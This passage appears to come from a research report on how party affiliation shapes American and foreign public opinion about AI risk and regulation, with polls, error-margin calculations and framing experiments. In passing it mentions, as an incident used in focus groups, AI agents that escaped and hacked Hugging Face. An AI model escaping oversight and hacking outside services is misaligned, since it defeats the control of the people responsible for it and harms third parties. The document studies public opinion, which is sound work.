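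Leicht favors several separate safety groups over a single alliance, with each group able to make the case to a different political camp. A group of China hawks could present tests of advanced models as a national security measure, while a group close to the unions could present them as a check on employers. Sanders and Bannon would not have to agree about China to support the same tests. Leicht acknowledges the counterargument that the movement should fund one coalition because Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't win without unions and child safety groups. He doubts that more money for one coalition would achieve much once AI has become a major public issue.

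The post about the 2028 primaries similarly suggests that advocates look for a presidential candidate in each party, because both will have open contests and a president worried about AI could slow its development without waiting for Congress. Commenters replied that voters rank the economy and immigration far above AI, and that few would choose a nominee because of AI. The post's defenders expect that to change if people lose jobs or suffer from hacking by AI. They compare the present to January 2020, when few Americans expected the government to do much about COVID-19.

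## How has party affiliation related to concern about AI over time?

Safety advocates who argue about whether to join the left are partly guessing about voters, and the party whose voters worry more about AI has already changed once. In 2021 Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats. By 2025 there was no difference, and in September 2026 two polls found Democrats much more worried.

### Pew's question since 2021

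The Pew Research Center has the longest series of surveys, which ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks the answers down by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate and comes from a Tech Brew (2025) report that Republicans were then about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned.

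| More concerned than excited | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% | not published | not published |

Concern rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all of the overall increase came after December 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for a few weeks and overall concern was still at 38 percent. Overall concern then hardly changed for three years, but only because Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 while Democratic concern rose by 5.

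Before asking the question in 2021, Pew explained that AI programs learn tasks that people usually do. This probably made little difference, because the 2022 survey dropped the explanation and got almost the same result (Pew Research Center, 2026). A bigger limitation is that the question is about daily life. Someone annoyed by customer service chatbots and someone who expects human extinction can both answer "more concerned than excited".

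Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives June 2026 results by age but not by party. The overall figure doesn't show whether the parties were still equally concerned, since it also stayed flat while one was overtaking the other.

### Trust changed with the president

The parties also traded places on trust, and this time they passed each other. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, compared Pew's February 2026 survey with one from 2024:

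| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The simplest explanation for the first change is that "the US government" meant the Biden administration in 2024 and the Trump administration in 2026. Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. A Democrat with no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI may therefore want much more regulation. Even with their own party in power, 61 percent of Republicans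 had little or no confidence in the government.

The change of president doesn't directly explain the second change, because most of the large AI companies had the same bosses in both years. But many of those bosses had moved closer to Trump. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over surveillance and weapons, had a gap of only one point. Republicans therefore don't seem to take their opinion of each company simply from Trump, or Anthropic would probably have done much worse among them.

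Confidence in AI itself followed the same pattern. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent despite these shifts.

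### How large does a gap have to be?

A small gap between the parties in a poll may be due to chance, because a different sample would have given slightly different numbers. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania illustrates how to check. The center questioned 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, including 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, and published the full results in its *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026).

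The margin of error on the gap between two groups, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1.96 × √[ D × ( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave a particular answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. D is the design effect, which accounts for weighting. If too few young men reply, for example, pollsters count each young man's answer more heavily, which makes the results less precise. Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, so its sample of 643 Democrats was about as precise as a purely random sample of 385.

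The margin is widest when both shares are 50 percent, because p(1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. In that case it is

1.96 × √[ 1.67 × ( 0.25/643 + 0.25/515 ) ] = 1.96 × √0.00146 ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The actual margins are slightly smaller, because the shares were not exactly 50 percent:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | ±7.3 |
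| Opposes new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | ±7.2 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | ±6.8 |

The five-point gap on AI's impact may be due to chance, since the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 12 points. The other two gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The calculation applies one design effect to both parties, which is only approximately right, but no realistic correction would change these conclusions.

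Annenberg had asked the same question in February and March and found a seven-point gap, again with Democrats more pessimistic. The second survey adds less evidence than a repeated result normally would, because 1,241 people took part in both and it mostly shows that they hadn't changed their minds.

Opposition to new data centres nearby rose among both Democrats and Republicans. In the spring, 57 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans opposed them. Four months later, Republican opposition had almost reached the Democrats' spring level, but the gap between the parties remained large because Democratic opposition had also risen.

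### Which fears divide the parties?

Extinction divides the parties less than many other worries about technology. A YouGov survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March 2026 asked how concerned people were about technology's effects:

| Very or somewhat concerned about | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% |
| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% |
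| Moral values | 63% | 75% |
| A technology ending the human race | 46% | 37% |

The parties differ by 26 points on discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics, and by 9 on the central fear of AI safety. The comparison is imperfect because the question covered all technology, and some people were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons. But Annenberg found a similar pattern when it asked about AI specifically. The parties were 21 points apart on harm to the environment and 16 on harm to jobs, but only 9 on both children's safety online and privacy.

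In the September 2026 poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, equal shares of Trump and Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

These fears seem to have little influence on how people vote. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People who really expected AI to kill them would surely rank it above everyday concerns such as petrol prices. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast.

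### How an advocacy group found agreement

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes partisan differences over AI safety as "negligible". The institute polls voters and argues for AI regulation. Its release of earlier results, *New Polling* (2026), quoted a representative of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saying "that's why we need AI legislation now".

In June 2026 the institute polled 1,007 likely voters on three statements about controlling AI. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Nearly as many in each party agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

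The third statement, printed in full in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), was that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed. But the statement combines two claims and presents the risk as a fact, so someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and none of the three statements included a drawback or an objection.

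Support was lower when the institute included both sides' arguments. Fifty-nine percent still supported government testing after reading that it might slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over companies. Support was higher among Republicans (65 percent) than Democrats (56 percent), perhaps because of the question's emphasis on national security.

The institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several did, but not the one behind its headline result, in which voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. That question described guardrails as stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and listed no drawbacks. The alternative was no new rules for the companies, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, a position few opponents of a particular AI law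 would recognise as their own.

The institute also says that its widest partisan gap was 11 points, on export controls. Its own toplines contain wider ones:

| Preferred option | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Review like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| No local data centres, rather than data centres with guardrails | 44% | 29% | 15 |
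| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |

The sample was smaller than Annenberg's, so by the same calculation, only gaps of about ten points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on the two bans are well above that. Most Republicans still chose a temporary ban over no regulation, but they were much less likely to do so than Democrats.

The sample may be a problem too. The institute recruits from online panels that anyone can join, and its results by age look odd. It found that 41 percent of voters under 35 and 73 percent of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited. In the same month, Pew found 55 percent among adults under 30 and 59 percent among those 65 and over. The questions and age groups differed slightly, and the institute surveyed only likely voters, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.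 However, YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar answers.

Better evidence supports its main point. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also agreed about protecting workers, but Democrats cared more about the environment and Republicans cared more about competing with China.

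Republicans can want to compete with China and still support AI regulation. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that more Republicans wanted stricter AI rules than opposed them, even when told that America might lose its lead. Republicans were still more opposed than Democrats.

### Concern, trust or policy?

In Annenberg's spring survey, the gap between Democrats and Republicans depended on the question. The parties were 7 points apart on whether AI's impact would be negative and 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate it. They were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, with 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans saying she would have. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports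 that this was the smallest such gap among eight issues. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points.

Of trust, policy and general concern, trust was therefore the most polarised, at least when a question involved politicians. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much the government should do and about the strictest remedies, but hardly at all about the aim of keeping AI under control. Their general concern about AI barely differed in the first half of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the Associated Press-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

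Some of the remaining party gaps in concern may have little to do with politics. The economists Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats used AI for more of their work than Republicans did, but the gap disappeared after they adjusted for education, industry and occupation. Democrats are more likely to have the kind of office job that AI can do. This could also help explain gaps in concern, since people whose jobs are exposed to AI have more reason to worry about it. The published party breakdowns don't adjust for such differences.

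By autumn, concern about AI was beginning to divide the parties. In July, YouGov found that 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. The two pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the gap may not really have grown by ten points. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

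YouGov conducted that poll within a week of Trump dismissing the risks as a hoax. His remarks may have reassured Republicans, or the escapes of AI agents that summer may have alarmed Democrats more than Republicans. Polls like these can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even if Trump did influence Republicans, more than half of them still thought AI was developing too fast.

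## Does political identity change how people receive warnings about AI?

Unlike polls, experiments can test whether a politician's remarks change anyone's mind. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the message.

Several research teams have run such experiments on AI, but hardly any have linked a warning of AI catastrophe to a political party. The evidence on how that link affects people's reactions is mostly indirect, and some comes from other issues, such as climate change and trade.

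### Three ways identity could matter

People may take their opinion of AI from their party's leaders. A Republican who hears Trump call the risks a hoax would then worry less, and might worry less still after hearing Sanders demand a ban. People may also judge a warning by who gives it, even if neither party has taken a position. A conservative might discount a professor, and a socialist might discount Sam Altman, without looking at the evidence. Or people may deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution, which psychologists call solution aversion. If regulation is the only remedy proposed, someone who hates federal regulation has a motive to think AI is harmless.

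| Mechanism | What a researcher would vary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Following party leaders | Which party supports or opposes a claim | People move towards their own leaders and away from the other party's |
| Judging the messenger | Who gives the warning | The same words work better from someone the audience trusts |
| Solution aversion | The remedy attached to the warning | Fewer people believe in the danger when the remedy clashes with their politics |

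The best strategy for safety advocates depends on which of these explanations is correct. If voters follow leaders, advocates need support from Republican politicians. If the messenger matters most, they need different spokespeople. If solution aversion matters most, they need remedies that conservatives can accept.

### Beliefs that already follow party lines

For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then grouped them by their answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that they found four types of belief. Some people expected AI to help both workers and consumers. A significant share saw it as a threat to both, and these people preferred policies that delay job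 losses to ones that help workers adapt, such as retraining. People's beliefs already aligned with their party preference.

Dolan suggests that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders, but this correlation from one survey cannot show that. Differences in occupation or values might explain the pattern instead. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that individualism and egalitarianism were both important predictors of attitudes to AI. People probably hold such values before they hear their leaders' views on AI.

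Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, much the same team, also ran an experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They varied how generative AI or offshoring would change jobs and prices, and asked people to judge the results. People preferred AI to offshoring, and Democrats did so most strongly. In every scenario they cared at least as much about prices as about jobs, which fits poorly with the left's focus on jobs. Because the researchers could randomly assign the scenarios but not the respondents' parties, the experiment shows how people react to lost jobs or lower prices, but not why Democrats reacted differently.

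*Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed there. Trump had won the election but not yet taken office, so the change can't be a response to what he did as president. The project suggests that people may like powerful technologies more when their own party is in power. That is plausible, but AI executives were also moving closer to Trump at the time, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

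### Following party leaders

The polling firm Verasight (2026) came close to testing a party cue on AI. In June 2026 it surveyed 1,690 adults about a proposal to transfer AI companies' stock, the idea behind Sanders's plan for public ownership. With Sanders's name attached, 48 percent of Republicans supported it. Many Republicans were therefore willing to back an idea linked to him, but that figure alone doesn't show how many his name put off. The survey also measured support for a proposal rather than reactions to warnings about AI, and someone might want a share of AI companies because they expect AI to go well.

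Experiments on other issues better show how strong such cues can be. Ma and Miles (2025) invented an American free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. People liked the agreement significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. An invented agreement resembles a new AI bill in that hardly anyone has an opinion about it beforehand. But people in the experiment also had little besides the parties' positions to judge it by.

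Party cues seem to have weaker effects in ordinary news. PoliSciData summarises an experiment in which 12,177 Americans read real articles about political proposals. Researchers made a second version of each of the 70 articles without the party cues. The cues had mostly modest effects, smaller than in many earlier experiments with artificial material.

Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested whether people rely on party cues because they lack information or because they don't think hard enough. Clear information about a policy reduced the cues' influence, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Most voters know little about AI policy, so a party's position might influence them a good deal until somebody explains what a bill would do.

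None of these experiments measured whether people believed in a danger. The closest analogy is climate change, where Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that cues from leading Democrats made Republicans more sceptical. But those cues accumulated over decades, whereas by 2026 the parties had been fighting about AI for only a few years.

Many Republicans differed from Trump on AI safety just after he called the risks a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Seventy-three percent of Republicans said they put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28 percent thought Trump did. While 77 percent approved of his performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure about it. However, "safety" is an easy word to endorse, and the poll had no comparison group that hadn't heard about his remarks.

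### Judging the messenger

Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans looking for guidance on AI safety said they trusted university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, among others. One in five said they trusted nobody. But people who say they trust professors may still respond to one exactly as they would to anyone else.

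Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found roughly that. They ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they had registered their hypotheses in advance, with 2,142 Americans. Participants read that AI would help the environment or harm it, and the message came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and their ratings differed from the control group's as follows:

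| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the messages made a large difference. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with that many comparisons one such result could easily be due to chance. The negative messages also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points and lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a warning about one harm can make people more pessimistic about AI in general.

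This was a weak test of whether the messenger matters, however, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science, and neither messenger belonged to a party. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a broader experiment that randomly varied both the message and its source. Their messages concerned racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not machines escaping human control.

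The messenger seemed to matter more in focus groups that dealt with catastrophe directly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. In the first script, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

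In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risks plausible, and the story reminded people of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

Talking about incidents rather than quoting billionaires is sensible advice for advocates, but the evidence for it is thin. The focus groups were small, participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, and Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, since users didn't think it applied to them, and argued that AI is dehumanising instead. The results also can't show whether conservatives distrusted the executives for political reasons or just wanted better evidence than somebody's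 opinion.

### Disliking the solution

The standard experiment on solution aversion concerns climate change. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University gave people the same scientific statement about how much the planet would warm, but varied the proposed policy response. When the policy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted the statement. When it relied on the free market, such as through green technology, 55 percent did. The policy made no difference to Democrats. But Campbell and Kay found a similar aversion among liberals when the subject was violent crime and the unwelcome solution was looser gun control.

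Campbell told Physics Today, in *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science*, that this "puts a label and framework around a concept" already present in work on motivated reasoning, people's habit of reaching the conclusions they want.

An AI version of the climate experiment would give everyone the same warning about losing control of a machine, pair it with either a federal licensing requirement or a remedy that conservatives prefer, and ask how likely people thought the danger was. Without such an experiment, the climate result is only suggestive about AI. By 2014 Republicans and Democrats had argued about carbon taxes for years, so Republicans knew which party favoured regulation, but party positions on AI remedies are less settled. Many conservatives like the idea of a law that lets parents sue a chatbot company, and Republicans who hear a warning about AI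 may not immediately think of a policy they hate.

Many people also seem able to accept the danger and reject the remedy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's account of its September poll, in which most people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Some people may still have doubted the danger because they didn't want to slow down, but this solution aversion can't be universal.

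The focus groups gave similar results. Participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men objected that American regulation would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. The word "regulation" may have made conservatives less willing to accept rules on AI, but there was no sign in the groups that it changed how dangerous they thought AI was.

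### Do people excuse their own party?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested whether party loyalty affects how people judge misuse of AI. In June 2024 they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, others read about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing.

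Democrats and Republicans both recognised that their own party had broken the rules of fair campaigning, but they didn't like the party any less. Loyalty can't fully explain this, because they didn't lower their opinion of the other party either, and independents didn't lower their opinion of either one. People have known the two parties for years, and a short text about campaign tactics probably wasn't enough to change their minds. Many may already have rated the other party about as low as they could.

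People put some of the blame on AI instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Twenty-nine percent of the control group agreed, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about campaigns using AI to deceive. Because the researchers assigned the texts at random, they could conclude that the reading caused this nine-point rise. In the party experiment, Democrats also became more supportive of a halt, whichever party had used AI deceptively.

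In the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats wanted a halt. The samples were not representative, but the gap fits Pew's finding that Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. The gap also makes it hard to argue that a halt is naturally a left-wing demand.

Toscano and Stone tested the reverse, whether a candidate's position on AI changes how voters see the candidate. They randomly paired a party with a position and asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate with that combination. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates from their own party who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among Trump voters in the 17 states where he had done best, but helped them among his voters in Democratic states. Party identity alone can't account for that difference.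 Toscano and Stone acknowledge, though, that people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

### The same warning for left and right

If political identity strongly affects how people receive warnings about AI, the same warning should affect the left and the right differently. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested for such a difference in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and November 2024, participants read either nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

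In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed the answers by the following number of percentage points:

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant effect |

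Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects by political ideology. People's views also didn't harden when they read something they disagreed with. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among those who had been optimistic, perhaps partly because people who were already worried had less room to become more worried.

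The invented politician had no party, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if Trump or Sanders gave the speech. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and no longer found any differences between the groups. Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have made participants forget the speech.

The petition results are discouraging for advocates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about human extinction don't mobilise the public and that campaigners should concentrate on concrete harms. Job loss is a concrete harm, yet the pessimistic statement about it made people want more policy without making them more willing to sign a petition. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that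 headlines about extinction do make people take it more seriously. It is less clear whether either kind of warning gets people to act.

Some Democrats have a more immediate reason to warn about jobs, because such warnings may win them support. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Blue Rose Research, combined experiments on more than a thousand videos and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example it prints warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs, then promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home. Viewers may have responded more to the promises than to the warning.

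ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the report "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF is a think tank funded partly by technology companies, but the description is fair, since the firm measured success by support for Democrats. A message can succeed by that measure and still make AI a more partisan issue, because if Democratic candidates all adopt it, Republicans will increasingly hear warnings about AI from people they vote against.

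A trial that began in August 2026 tests the effect of identity more directly. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial was due to end on 1 November, and its registry entry, last updated in September, lists no results. The trial may be too small to detect small effects. Wang expects to detect a difference between two of the groups only if it is at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment raised demand for intervention by about half that much.

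## Does the American pattern hold in other countries?

Most research on political identity and AI comes from the United States, which has only two large parties and is home to most of the leading AI companies. Surveys in other countries give little sign that voters on the left are more worried about AI, as we would expect if fear of AI were naturally left-wing. Left-wing parties' statements about AI vary more, even between neighbouring countries.

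### A choice between packages

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair. The features of the proposals varied at random. Each aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, left the rules to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

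Because the features vary independently, the researchers can measure how much each one matters. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Putting governments in charge instead of firms added 2.9 points, and so did making the rules international. People chose a proposal for innovation under national government rules about 43.7 percent of the time. Changing the aim to safety and the rules to international raises that to about 59 percent, the highest of any package. Keeping the innovation aim and national rules but letting firms write them lowers it to about 41 percent, the lowest of any package. Lundgren and Tallberg think this least popular package resembles current American policy.

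The countries differed considerably. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chances:

| Country | Safety, not innovation | Governments, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
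| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Americans were much closer to Germans than to Chinese respondents on safety. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference (last column), which is awkward for supporters of a treaty, such as Sanders.

### Ideology and perceived risk

Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about equalising incomes, public ownership of business and whether governments should provide for everyone. They predicted that left-wing respondents would be keener on government rules than right-wing ones. The difference was modest, and ideology had little effect on the other choices either.

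They also asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. People on the left scored 0.09 points above those in the centre and people on the right scored 0.04 below them, but both differences could be due to chance. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, a gap nearly five times as large as the one between left and right.

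The comparison makes perceived risk look like a slightly better predictor than it is, because people who have just called AI a risk will tend to agree that it needs regulation, whereas a question about incomes has nothing to do with AI. Perceived risk is also not a strong predictor in absolute terms. Its correlation with support for regulation was 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.02 for ideology. Age, education and income each made about as much difference as perceived risk.

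Across the seven countries, people on the right were slightly more likely to call AI a risk, with a correlation of 0.10. This counts against the idea that ideology still matters indirectly, by making people on the left see more risk in AI.

None of this contradicts the American polls, because economic ideology is not the same as party loyalty. A Republican who wants more equal incomes would count as left-wing on one of these three questions and might still follow Trump on AI. The survey also predates the escapes of 2026 and Trump's claim that the risks are a hoax. "Safety" included harms in offices, police stations and wars, so people could choose it without having thought about superintelligence.

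### Do elites want less safety?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The safety result counts against the idea that AI safety is an elite worry, and it fits the Canadian surveys in which citizens wanted more protection from immediate harm than their local politicians did.

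Some of the gap may come from differences between countries, though. The comparison pools all seven countries. In the Indian sample 48 percent had high incomes, and in the Chinese sample 35 percent did, compared with 13 or 14 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. China also had the strongest preference for government control. A comparison within each country would be more convincing.

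### German Greens and American Democrats

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) compare partisans directly in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, which surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. Respondents rated the importance of various qualities in an AI service on a scale from 1 to 7. These included safety, meaning measures to stop the AI producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content, and an effort to reduce bias so that the AI treats different groups fairly. Americans rated both as more important than Germans did.

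The researchers then compared supporters of the German Greens and of the American Democrats with everyone else in their country:

| Importance of | Green supporters | Democratic supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.31 | +0.16* |
| Reducing bias | +0.40 | +0.05* |

\* Could be due to chance.

These figures show what party adds after adjusting for a person's position on a left-right scale and other factors, so they don't establish that party matters more in Germany. Among Americans, concern about bias rose by about 0.11 points with each step toward the liberal end of a seven-step scale, so adjusting for ideology had already removed much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. Green supporters were also a small group, about 15 percent of the German sample, while 47 percent of the Americans leaned Democratic. A small party's supporters are more likely to share its particular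 priorities. The difference between the two countries was statistically clear only for bias.

Gender mattered more than party in America. Women there rated safety 0.69 points higher than men did and bias 0.53 points higher.

Green supporters cared about both goals, so there was no sign that concern about bias crowded out concern about safety. However, safety here meant preventing harms such as a chatbot explaining how to make a bomb. An earlier telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted for the German government in June 2023, asked about loss of control. About 70 percent agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable.

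Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, reanalysed the answers with a statistical model of how people's opinions depend on one another. They estimated that 94 percent of left-wing voters and 88 percent of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI. Voting intention explained about 13 percent of the variation in support for such requirements but none of the variation in fear of losing control, though the model leaves out links too weak to detect. This resembles the American finding that the parties disagree more about what to do than about whether to worry.

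### The German and French left

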